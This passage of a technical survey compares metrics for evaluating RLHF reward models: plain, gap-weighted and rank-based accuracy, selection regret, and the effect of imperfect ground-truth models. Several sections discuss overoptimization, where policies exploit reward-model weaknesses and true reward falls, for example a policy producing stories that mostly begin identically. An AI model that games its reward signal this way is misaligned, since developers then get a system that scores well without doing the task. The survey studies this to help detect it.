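Gap-weighted accuracy depends on the ground truth's numbers as well as its order. Some changes to those numbers are harmless. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, and adding a different constant for each prompt does not affect any gap. The second point is convenient, since preference data never determine those constants. But a change that stretches one part of the scale and compresses another can reverse the result, even if it keeps every response in the same order:

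| Ground-truth rewards of the four responses | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.80, 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Squared: 1.00, 0.81, 0.64, 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Tenth power: 1.00, 0.35, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Plain accuracy is the same in all three rows. Squaring is enough to put B ahead, and it is not an extreme transformation like the tenth power.

Arguably, the weights should respond to such a change, because the rows describe different situations. In the last row, the second and third responses are poor, so confusing them with the best one is a serious mistake. A user who accepts this argument should prefer B. But the user would need to know which row is correct, and a ranking of the responses can't show that.

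Bradley-Terry training offers one answer because it ties the reward gap to the share of annotators who would prefer the better response. A gap of 0.1 between the two best responses implies that 52.5% would prefer the better one. Raising the rewards to the tenth power widens the gap to 0.65, which implies 66%. Estimating that percentage for one pair takes many votes, but checking the scale as a whole is much easier. A researcher could collect several hundred pairs with gaps close to 1, get one human judgment on each, and see whether people agree with the ground truth about 73% of the time. Repeating this at gaps of 0.5, 2 and 3 would show whether the scale is stretched.

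Not every ground truth has a scale of this kind. Wen and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores when they train their reward models, which pulls the scores toward zero and makes the gaps smaller than training on preferences alone would. In *RMB*, a benchmark of reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 5 by how many of up to five desired features they contain. A one-point gap means roughly one more feature, but the features may differ in importance. This is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, because their task defines the prize a route collects, so the prize doesn't have to be estimated.

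### When a few pairs carry most of the weight

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, of which 90 have a gap of 0.2 and 10 have a gap of 3. The gaps add up to 48, and the ten large ones account for 30 of that, or 63%. One proxy ranks 80% of the small-gap pairs correctly but only half of the large-gap ones, so its plain accuracy is 77% and its gap-weighted accuracy is 61%. A second proxy ranks 65% of the small-gap pairs and all ten large-gap pairs correctly, which gives it a lower plain accuracy of 68.5% but a higher gap-weighted accuracy of 87%.

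If the ten gaps are real, this concentration is justified, since most of the reward at stake lies in those pairs. But it also makes the score more uncertain. A common measure of the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum g_i)^2 / \sum g_i^2$, comes to about 25 here. If errors were equally likely on all pairs, the weighted score would be about as uncertain as a plain accuracy based on 25 pairs, which is too few to separate proxies that differ by a few points. The effective size shrinks less when gaps vary less. For the normally distributed rewards of the previous model, it is $2/\pi$ of the actual number, so 1,000 pairs count as about 640.

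More seriously, the ground-truth model may be wrong about its largest gaps. It may give an extreme score to an odd response, such as one in the wrong language or full of repeated text, because it was not trained on anything like it. A pair containing such a response counts as at most one error under plain accuracy, but with gap weighting it can determine which reward model scores higher. Capping the gaps is an obvious precaution.

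RMB includes only pairs whose ratings differ by less than 2.5 on the five-point scale, because Zhou and colleagues wanted the benchmark to be difficult. That makes sense for distinguishing strong reward models, but it excludes the pairs on which an error would be most serious, and weighting the remaining pairs by their gaps cannot make up for the missing ones.

### Whether preferences determine a gap at all

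A more basic objection is the doubt, already mentioned, that comparisons determine any numerical reward. Sriraman and Block, who hold this view, measure a reward model's quality by its pairwise win-rate error. For two responses sampled independently from the starting policy, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if reward function $r$ scores $y$ above $y'$, ½ if it ties them, and 0 otherwise. The error is the average disagreement,

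$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\,|\phi_{r_P}(y,y') - \phi_{r_G}(y,y')|\,\big]$$

Without ties, this is one minus plain accuracy on pairs from the starting policy.

Sriraman and Block also point out that the number of comparisons needed to fit a Bradley-Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward. This is because, under the model, annotators should choose the worse response about once in 150 comparisons at a gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. A few thousand comparisons are too few to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 by how often the worse response wins. Adding comparisons with responses of intermediate quality helps, since they split one large gap into several smaller ones, but the data still provide the least information about the largest gaps, which have the most weight in the metric.

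Ignoring gap size can also mislead. If a proxy ranks 99 pairs with a gap of 0.1 correctly and one pair with a gap of 10 incorrectly, its pairwise error is only 1%. But its gap-weighted accuracy is 9.9/19.9, or just under 50%, so choosing the response it scores higher in each pair yields slightly less ground-truth reward on average than choosing at random. Whether the weighted score is a fair measure of the proxy depends on whether the gap of 10 reflects a real difference in quality.

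In an experiment with a ground-truth reward model, whether to weight pairs by the reward gap depends largely on how the researchers will judge the trained policies. If they will use average ground-truth reward, they are already treating the size of the gaps as meaningful, and it would be inconsistent to treat it as meaningless when evaluating the proxy. If they will instead measure how often the ground truth prefers a policy's responses, weighting by the gap is inappropriate.

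Even then, plain accuracy doesn't quite match. The best-of-2 argument works for any numerical measure of quality, so we can replace each response's reward with its win rate against the other responses. The gap between two responses then becomes the difference in their ranks. In the four-response example, the rank gaps are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. A gets 6/10 and B gets 9/10.

Doubling these scores and subtracting one gives 0.2 and 0.8, the Spearman rank correlations of the two proxies with the ground truth. Without ties, weighting pairs by rank gap always gives Spearman's coefficient on a different scale, just as counting all pairs equally gives Kendall's. Spearman's coefficient is thus a form of gap weighting that is unaffected by any order-preserving change to the ground truth's scores. It needs several responses per prompt, and it treats every step in rank as equally important,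 so A gets little credit for always placing the worthless response last.

### Other ways to let clear cases count for more

A less drastic remedy for differences in scale is to compute gap-weighted accuracy for each prompt and then average. Suppose a second prompt has four responses with rewards ten times as large as those in the example. With pooled gaps, a proxy that orders the first prompt's responses as A does and the second's as B does gets 0.75, and one that does the reverse gets 0.86. Averaging by prompt gives both 0.81. This keeps a prompt with widely spread rewards from dominating the result, but it also gives full weight to prompts where all the responses are about equally good, so the choice hardly matters. With only one pair per prompt, the gap cancels out and the result is plain accuracy.

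Dropping pairs with small gaps is simpler than weighting them. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the three pairs that include the worthless response, and A gets 3/3 while B gets 2/3. The remaining pairs count equally, so a single extreme gap cannot dominate the score. But which pairs remain still depends on the reward scale. If we raise the rewards to the tenth power, the same threshold leaves the three pairs that include the best response, and B wins by 3/3 to 1/3.

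Human annotators can provide a rough estimate of the gap. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure", and reported accuracy separately for each level. Accuracy was highest for the strongest preferences and fell toward chance for the weakest. Reporting accuracy this way avoids having to decide how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one. It would also have revealed proxy B's problem, since B's only error would appear among the clearest cases. But it produces several numbers, and two proxies may each score higher on some of them.

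RMB's confidence weighting comes closest to testing the whole idea empirically. Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct each compare the two responses in a pair ten times. The pair's confidence $c$ is the share of the twenty votes that went to the more popular response. A reward model scores $c$ for agreeing with the label and $1-c$ for disagreeing, so the two scores differ by $2c - 1$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.

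If the votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula, $2c-1$ would equal $\tanh(g/2)$, which is about half the gap when the gap is small, 0.46 at a gap of 1, 0.91 at a gap of 3, and never more than 1. Confidence weighting would then be gap weighting with a cap. Zhou and colleagues did find that low confidence was more common where the difference in ratings was small.

Weighting pairs by confidence did not improve the rank correlation between reward models' RMB scores and the quality of the responses the models chose. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having the models choose among five responses to prompts from outside benchmarks. They suspect that the weighting makes the test easier by reducing the influence of pairs that 70-billion-parameter models find hard.

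Another reason, judging by the published scores, may be that weighting barely changed the order of the reward models. Of the eight models with weighted scores on helpfulness, only ArmoRM clearly moved on the pairwise test, from second place to fifth. On the sets with several dispreferred responses, the only change in order was a swap between two adjacent models 0.1 points apart. Because the ranking stayed nearly the same, its correlation could hardly have improved much, so the result is weak evidence against weighting in general.

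Weighting raised the scores of all sixteen systems in the comparison, including the general language models. Their errors must therefore lie mostly in low-confidence pairs, much as they would with independent noise, and weighting should then not change the systems' order much. RMB had also excluded the pairs with the largest rating differences, which left less room for the systems to differ on clear cases.

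The votes are also an imperfect substitute for a reward gap. Human annotators agreed with one another on 66% of the pairs with confidence below 0.7 and 79% of those above 0.9, so people often disagreed even on pairs where the two models' votes were nearly unanimous. The two voting models also had the largest increases, 4.7 points each, although GPT-4o gained almost as much. When a model's votes on a pair are split, that pair gets less weight, so the model's likely errors count for less. Any proxy that resembles the model supplying the gaps could have the same advantage.

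## Testing the metrics against optimized policies

Plain and gap-weighted accuracy sometimes rank different proxies higher, and the formulas alone cannot show which choice leads to a better policy. To find out, researchers optimize a policy against each proxy and check how well each metric's ranking of the proxies matches the policies' ground-truth gains. This takes the compute that the metrics are supposed to save, so most experiments that train policies compare fewer than twenty proxies.

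### Share of gain kept and selection regret

The size of a gain depends on the scale of the ground truth, so comparing gains across ground truths requires a common unit. Wen and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average ground-truth reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The policies $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ come from optimizing the proxy and the ground truth with the same settings. NDR stands for "normalised drop ratio", but "share of gain kept" describes it better. It is 1 if the proxy served as well as the ground truth, 0 if the policy did not improve, and negative if the policy got worse. With PPO it can exceed 1, since a training run on the ground truth does not always find the best policy.

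The paper confusingly calls NDR a measure of "policy regret", although higher NDR is better and lower regret is better. It formally defines regret as the shortfall from the best policy within a given KL, divided by the difference between the best and worst such policies. Wen and colleagues estimate regret with NDR because the best policy is unknown and KL is hard to control exactly. When they report a positive correlation between accuracy and regret, they mean that more accurate proxies produced better policies.

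Selection regret really is a loss. It is the percentage of the best available gain that a developer gives up by choosing the proxy with the highest metric score:

$$\text{selection regret} = 100\% \times \frac{G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{picked}}}{G_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose optimizing the ground truth raises the average ground-truth reward by 2.0, while optimizing proxies A, B and C raises it by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, or 75%, 60% and 20% as much. A metric that ranks the proxies B, A, C has a selection regret of 20%, because a developer who picks the top-ranked proxy gains 1.2 instead of 1.5. A metric that ranks them A, C, B has no selection regret. Both metrics have a Kendall coefficient of 0.33, since each gets one of the three pairs wrong.

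A developer who needs only one reward model cares most about selection regret. But it depends on a single choice per experiment, so one lucky or unlucky training run can change it completely. Rank correlation uses all the proxies and is more stable, although it gives the order of two bad proxies as much weight as the order of the two best.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the ground truth

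Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each model. The flips are nested, so the training labels of a model with 5% flipped and one with 15% flipped would differ on 10% of the pairs. Each model served as the ground truth for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations of ground truth and proxy. Ten optimized policies are enough for all 90 combinations, because any of the ten models can score any policy.

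The policies also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers took 2,733 distinct prompts from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and measured accuracy on RewardBench's own response pairs. For best-of-n, they drew 1,280 responses per prompt, which required about 35 million scores from the ten reward models. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero.

| Agreement between accuracy and share of gain kept | Best-of-1280 | PPO |
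|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A Kendall coefficient of 0.66 means that ranking by accuracy puts two proxies in the right order about 83% of the time. For PPO, it does so about 73% of the time. The last row covers only the proxy that a developer would pick. The score is 1 if that proxy's policy is the best of the nine, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. A random pick would average 0.31. Picking by accuracy is therefore much better than guessing, but it often misses the best proxy.

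Wen and colleagues expected closer agreement for best-of-n because it is more stable and stays closer to the starting policy. A KL penalty should have a similar effect on PPO. In a follow-up with the same reward models, Spearman's coefficient rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty weight of 0.05, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the penalty improved the overall ordering and made the top pick worse. The result without a penalty should also match the 0.61 from the main experiment, and Wen and colleagues do not explain why it doesn't. If the same comparison can produce values 0.13 apart, the 0.14 difference between best-of-n and PPO is also uncertain.

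Accuracy also predicts the gain better when the proxies vary more. Wen and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with reward models built on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and again with models trained on 10% to 100% of the data, in steps of 10%. The correlation between accuracy and gain was much lower in the second experiment. They suspect that those models were too similar, since a metric can hardly rank proxies that barely differ. A developer choosing among several strong reward models faces the same difficulty.

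### Comparing metrics on five responses per prompt

The same ten models let Wen and colleagues compare plain accuracy with other metrics. They sampled five new responses to each prompt, which form ten pairs, and calculated how well each metric predicted the share of gain kept:

| Metric | Spearman with best-of-1280 gain | Spearman with PPO gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
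| Pair accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall coefficient | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson coefficient | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Best-of-5 gain (the best-of-5 score introduced earlier) uses the sizes of the ground-truth rewards, but it barely improves on plain accuracy for best-of-n and does no better for PPO. The Pearson coefficient uses the sizes of both models' scores and also improves very little on plain accuracy.

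Differences of about 0.01 in this table are too small to interpret. With all ten pairs and almost no ties, Kendall's coefficient is accuracy on another scale, so the two should order the proxies identically, yet their values differ by 0.009 and 0.015. Redrawing the responses also moved most values by 0.01 to 0.05.

Chatterjee's ξ has the highest values, but it gives a perfect ranking and a completely reversed one the same score. It sorts the responses by ground-truth reward and adds up how far the proxy's rank moves from each response to the next, with smaller moves giving a higher score. With five responses, both rankings score 0.5 because the moves are equally small. This caused no problem here because none of the proxies scored bad responses higher overall, but a developer who used ξ alone could select a reward model that ranks everything backwards.

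Calibration error measures how closely a proxy's confidence matches its accuracy. The calculation groups pairs by the difference in their proxy scores, then compares each group's accuracy with the accuracy that the Bradley-Terry formula implies for that difference. One weakness of calibration error as a predictor of gains is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a proxy's scores changes its calibration error but not the response it picks in best-of-n, so two proxies that lead to identical results can have very different calibration errors.

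Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by about 0.02 for best-of-n and 0.03 for PPO. Part of this gain comes from having more data. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed, having more responses per prompt was still generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

The near-tie between plain accuracy and best-of-5 gain is weak evidence against using reward gaps. Randomly flipping labels mostly changes how noisy the proxies are, but plain and gap-weighted accuracy can disagree only when proxies differ in where they make errors. Wen and colleagues also did not test gap-weighted accuracy.

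Even these similar proxies did not all fit the independent-noise model, under which the true reward never falls. At high KL, the true reward hardly fell with one of the ten models as ground truth, but it fell clearly for nearly every proxy with another, even though the accuracies were similar. Two proxies with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how far a policy can be optimized against them before the true reward falls.

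### Human votes on nine trained policies

A second reward model only approximates human judgment, so some experiments have people judge the policies instead. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark and tested its metrics against human votes on trained policies.

PPE has two datasets. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The answers come from 20 models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from the same language model, some correct and some incorrect.

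Seven of the twelve metrics use the votes. One is plain pair accuracy. Three compare the reward model's results for the 20 language models with the voters' results, using Spearman and Kendall coefficients for their ranking and a Pearson coefficient for their win rates against one another. The other three measure whether the reward model separates the language models with justified confidence.

The other five metrics use the checkable answers. Two of them are pair accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses overall. The remaining three describe best-of-k selection as k grows from 1 to 32: the highest share of correct picks at any k, the share at k = 32, and the average squared shortfall from the best available response.

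To test which metrics predict training results, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they labeled the response it scored highest as preferred and another, at a randomly drawn rank, as dispreferred. They trained each policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to dispreferred ones without sampling new responses during training. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies and three unmodified models, casting 12,190 votes over six days.

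| Reward model | Accuracy on votes (%) | Spearman, ranking of 20 language models (×100) | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 90.5 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 76.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 89.2 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 88.1 | 1176 |
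| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 76.4 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 86.0 | 1172 |

The untrained policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. Its rank correlation with that score, calculated from the table, is 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the Spearman metric. A developer who chose by accuracy would have zero selection regret, because they would pick Athene-RM-70B, whose policy gained the most, 38 points. A developer who chose by the Spearman metric would pick Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose policy ended 5 points below its starting level, and would miss the entire available gain.

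Among the metrics based on checkable answers, pair accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the Arena scores best, while the best-of-k metrics did worse. Mathematics was the most informative subject. Frick and colleagues point out that DPO on a fixed set of responses gives the policy little chance to exploit the reward model, so metrics designed to detect overoptimization may be more useful for PPO.

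They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluation and the Arena scores, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories of prompts. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. But with only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. The Arena scores are themselves uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, which is enough to change the order of neighboring policies.

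Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Wen and colleagues had found a positive relationship using the same benchmark's pairs, but their ten models were trained on labels ranging from clean to heavily corrupted, and they took the correct answers from the ground-truth reward model. Frick and colleagues chose models that scored high on RewardBench. When all the models do well on a test, the remaining differences in score may reflect how closely their training resembles the test more than how useful they are.

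### Ranking responses and ranking language models

On identical data, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models in the table and the highest Spearman coefficient. InternLM2-7B-Reward's accuracy is more than five points higher, but its Spearman coefficient is almost 20 points lower (on the table's scale of 100).

Accuracy measures how often the reward model agrees with individual human votes on which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The Spearman coefficient compares two rankings of the 20 language models, one based on the reward model's judgments across all the comparisons and the other on human votes. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors that help and hurt every model about equally often largely cancel. A reward model can therefore misjudge many individual pairs and still rank the language models well.

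Systematic errors don't cancel. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favors longer responses. Voters often do too, so its accuracy on the human votes is 59.8%, higher than that of three of the nine reward models in the table. When the shorter response won the vote, its accuracy was 6%. Its Spearman coefficient is only 0.34, because it consistently overrates language models that write long responses.

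The Spearman coefficient therefore suits comparing language models with a reward model. In training, the reward model has to choose among responses that all come from one policy, so recognizing which language model is generally better does not help. Pair accuracy is closer to this task, but it rewards agreement with the voters' preference for longer responses, and the Arena scores in the experiment reflect the same preference. When Frick and colleagues adjusted those scores for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while the metrics based on checkable answers predicted as well as before.

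### How RewardBench 2 scores relate to best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n makes it practical to test more reward models, because they can all score the same responses. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, with prompts from seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early training stage of an open language model. Across the reward models, the average quality of the chosen responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

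Domain scores predicted results especially well on benchmarks that test related skills. For example, the mathematics score predicted results on mathematics and coding. The factuality score had the highest correlation overall. The focus and ties scores predicted less, as expected, since none of the seven benchmarks directly tests those skills. The 113 reward models had a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation, so the figure of 0.87 does not mean that RewardBench 2 can reliably separate two reward models that score 74 and 75.

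PPO gave quite different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmarks. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, so a higher score within that range did not predict a better policy. These policies roughly matched a version of Tulu trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy.

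However, some of the highest-scoring reward models improved the policy barely or not at all. They had been built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the successful ones came from the Tulu models. This is surprising because both families descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training. A smaller drop occurred when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the drop remained.

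The cause is unknown. A reward model may judge responses more reliably when they resemble text its own starting model would produce, but the experiment did not test this. A reward model can also improve a policy from a different model family. In the experiment with human votes, a Llama policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward gained 26 Arena points. That policy learned by DPO from a fixed set of responses, however, and a mismatch may do more harm under PPO, which keeps moving the policy toward new responses.

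Using another benchmark would not have solved the problem, because a developer would have chosen from much the same top group. For the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy model, instead of using the finished reward model directly.

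### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Most of the proxies so far output a number. A generative reward model reads two responses and writes which one is better, sometimes after reasoning in text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared models that reason first with models that answer immediately, and found that policies trained with the more accurate kind were usually worse.

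The researchers tested the judges on creative writing. For the ground truth, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs. They trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and the immediate judges to reproduce the correct verdict.

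Each judge then trained a policy by online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new stories from the current policy and raises the probability of the one the judge prefers. The ground-truth model compared stories from different stages of training, and those comparisons gave every stage an Elo rating.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the ground truth more often on human-written stories. But the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, all except the one with the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters). Their advantage averaged 126 Elo points over all eight, and in five of them the 95% interval for the difference was above zero.

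The same mismatch appeared between versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the better policy. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the previous one, where the judges differed both in whether they reasoned and in how they were trained, but it covers only one judge in one kind of task.

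This is probably partly because the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the judges had to compare stories written by a changing policy. The experiment could not confirm this because the stored data did not let the researchers match verdicts on individual policy-written stories. Policies trained by reasoning judges did lose more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

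Which proxy appears better can therefore depend on when the policies are measured. One policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained with an untrained version of that judge was at 542 by the same step. The trained judge looks better only if researchers compare peaks rather than final policies. A developer without a ground truth cannot tell when the peak has passed, so comparing final policies may be more realistic.

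The ground truth in this study may also favor the immediate judges. It is itself an immediate judge from the same model family as the proxies, so it may share preferences unrelated to good writing with them. Raychev and colleagues asked a different Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies' peaks, and it preferred the story from the immediate judge's policy in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's best policy began with the same line. The experiment shows convincingly that accuracy on fixed data can fail to predict gains under a given ground truth, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer the stories that scored higher.

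### Testing a reward model on a ready-made sequence of policies

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training method rather than the reward model. Wang, Ou and colleagues avoid both problems in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* with the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). They construct one sequence of policies, ordered from worst to best, and check whether a candidate reward model ranks them in that order.

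The method starts from pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's actions) in which one is preferred to the other. It imitates the dispreferred trajectories to get a poor first policy. It uses the preferred ones to estimate how valuable each action would be if an expert took over afterwards. Each update then shifts the policy toward actions with a higher estimated value. Wang and colleagues prove that exact updates improve the policy at every step, even though the true reward is unknown.

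To evaluate a reward model, the method samples trajectories from every policy in the sequence, averages the rewards the model gives them, and ranks the policies by those averages. PPAC is the Spearman coefficient between this ranking and the known order, averaged over starting situations. It needs no ground-truth reward model, and the same sequence of policies can be reused to evaluate any number of reward models.

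Wang and colleagues report that PPAC outperformed existing metrics on grid navigation and continuous control tasks. They did not test it on language models, where one assumption of its proof would be hard to satisfy. The preferred trajectories must come from an optimal expert, but the preferred response in a typical preference pair is often just the better of two imperfect answers. PPAC also ranks whole policies, as PPE's Spearman metric does, and that metric hardly predicted the results of training. No policy in the sequence has been optimized against the candidate reward model, so PPAC could give a high score to a reward model with serious flaws that appear only after such optimization.

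## How the choice of ground-truth model changes the ranking

A proxy's ranking accuracy measures how often it agrees with the ground-truth model, which is itself a trained network. Replacing the ground-truth model can change which proxy ranks highest, and it also changes the measured gains that accuracy is supposed to predict. The effect depends largely on whether the proxies share the ground-truth model's errors.

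### Swapping proxy and ground truth

Without ties, plain accuracy is symmetric. If two models put 80% of pairs in the same order, each has an accuracy of 80% when the other is the ground truth. Wen and colleagues' chart of the accuracies among their ten reward models is symmetric for this reason. Shang and colleagues got nearly symmetric results with public models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 79.6% with ArmoRM as the ground truth, and ArmoRM scores 81.0% with the Skywork model as the ground truth. The two numbers would match on identical pairs without ties. An accuracy of 80% therefore can't be used to tell which model is wrong on the other 20%.

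The gain from optimization is not symmetric. In the earlier four-response example, the ground-truth rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.0, and proxy A orders the responses $y_3, y_2, y_1, y_4$. Suppose A's own scores, in that order, are 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0. A developer keeps the response that one model scores highest and measures its reward with the other:

| | A as proxy | A as ground truth |
|---|---|---|
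| Plain accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap-weighted accuracy | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Share of best-of-4 gain kept | 38% | -50% |

When A is the proxy, the developer picks $y_3$, which the ground truth scores nearly as high as the best response. When the roles are reversed, the developer picks $y_1$, which A scores very low. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in the share of gain kept either, and the values were more extreme under PPO than under best-of-n.

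### A ground truth with independent errors

Suppose that every pair has a correct order, that the ground truth finds it on a share $a$ of pairs, and that the proxy finds it on a share $p$. The two models agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since a pair has only one wrong order. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,p$$

With $a = 0.8$, a proxy that is right on 90% of pairs has a measured accuracy of 0.74, and one that is right on 80% has a measured accuracy of 0.68. The better proxy still scores higher, as it does whenever $a$ exceeds one half, but the difference between them is multiplied by $2a - 1$, which here reduces it from 10 points to 6.

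A smaller difference takes more data to detect. If the two proxies' errors are also independent of each other, putting the proxies two standard errors apart takes 100 pairs with a perfect ground truth and about 285 with the imperfect one.

The measured gap between the proxies shrinks further if they differ mainly on pairs that the ground truth often gets wrong. Suppose that all the models get half the pairs right. On the other half, the ground truth is right 60% of the time, one proxy 80% and the other 60%. The overall accuracies are the same as before, 0.8 for the ground truth and 0.9 and 0.8 for the proxies, but the measured accuracies are now 0.78 and 0.76. The ten-point gap shrinks to two points because the proxies differ only on pairs where the ground truth is only slightly better than chance.

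By the formula, even a perfect proxy has a measured accuracy of only $a$ when errors are independent. So if a proxy agrees with the ground truth more often than the ground truth agrees with the correct order, the two must share errors.

### Shared errors

Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which both models are wrong, minus the share that chance would produce. The share on which both are right rises by the same amount, so the measured accuracy becomes

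$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) + 2s$$

If a proxy copies a ground-truth model that is right on 80% of pairs ($a = 0.8$), both models are wrong on the same 20% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4% of pairs. The difference gives $s = 0.16$, and the proxy's measured accuracy is 1.00 even though it is right on only 80% of pairs.

Much less overlap is enough to reverse the order of two proxies. Suppose the ground-truth model is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. A proxy that is right on 80% of pairs would share 4 of those errors by chance. If it shares 8, its measured accuracy is 0.76, which is higher than the 0.74 measured for a proxy that is right on 90% of pairs and whose errors are independent of the ground truth's. More test data would only confirm the wrong order.

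Training on the same data is one likely source of shared errors, but an experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that overlapping label errors do not always make models share errors. They trained ten reward models on increasingly corrupted labels, with each model's flipped labels including all those flipped for the less corrupted models. A ground truth with 15% of its labels flipped therefore shares 90% of its labels with a proxy that has 5% flipped, but only 85% with a proxy trained on clean labels. If the networks simply reproduced their labels, the cleaner proxy would rank lower against this ground truth.

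Wen and colleagues instead found that agreement between two models generally rose as the noise in their training data fell. The networks seem to have averaged out most of the random label flips rather than learning them. A consistent bias in the labels, such as annotators preferring a certain style, would not average out.

Training data overlaps most among the proxies that Wen and colleagues trained on growing portions of the same dataset. Accuracy was a weaker predictor of the gain for these proxies. The models trained on 90% and 100% of the data shared nine tenths of it. High agreement among such models is not evidence that they are right, because they would also agree on any errors learned from the shared data.

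### The same selections under two ground truths

The choice of ground truth can determine whether overoptimization appears at all. In the two best-of-n comparisons by Wen and colleagues described earlier, the reward hardly fell under a ground-truth model trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy under one trained with 15% of its labels flipped.

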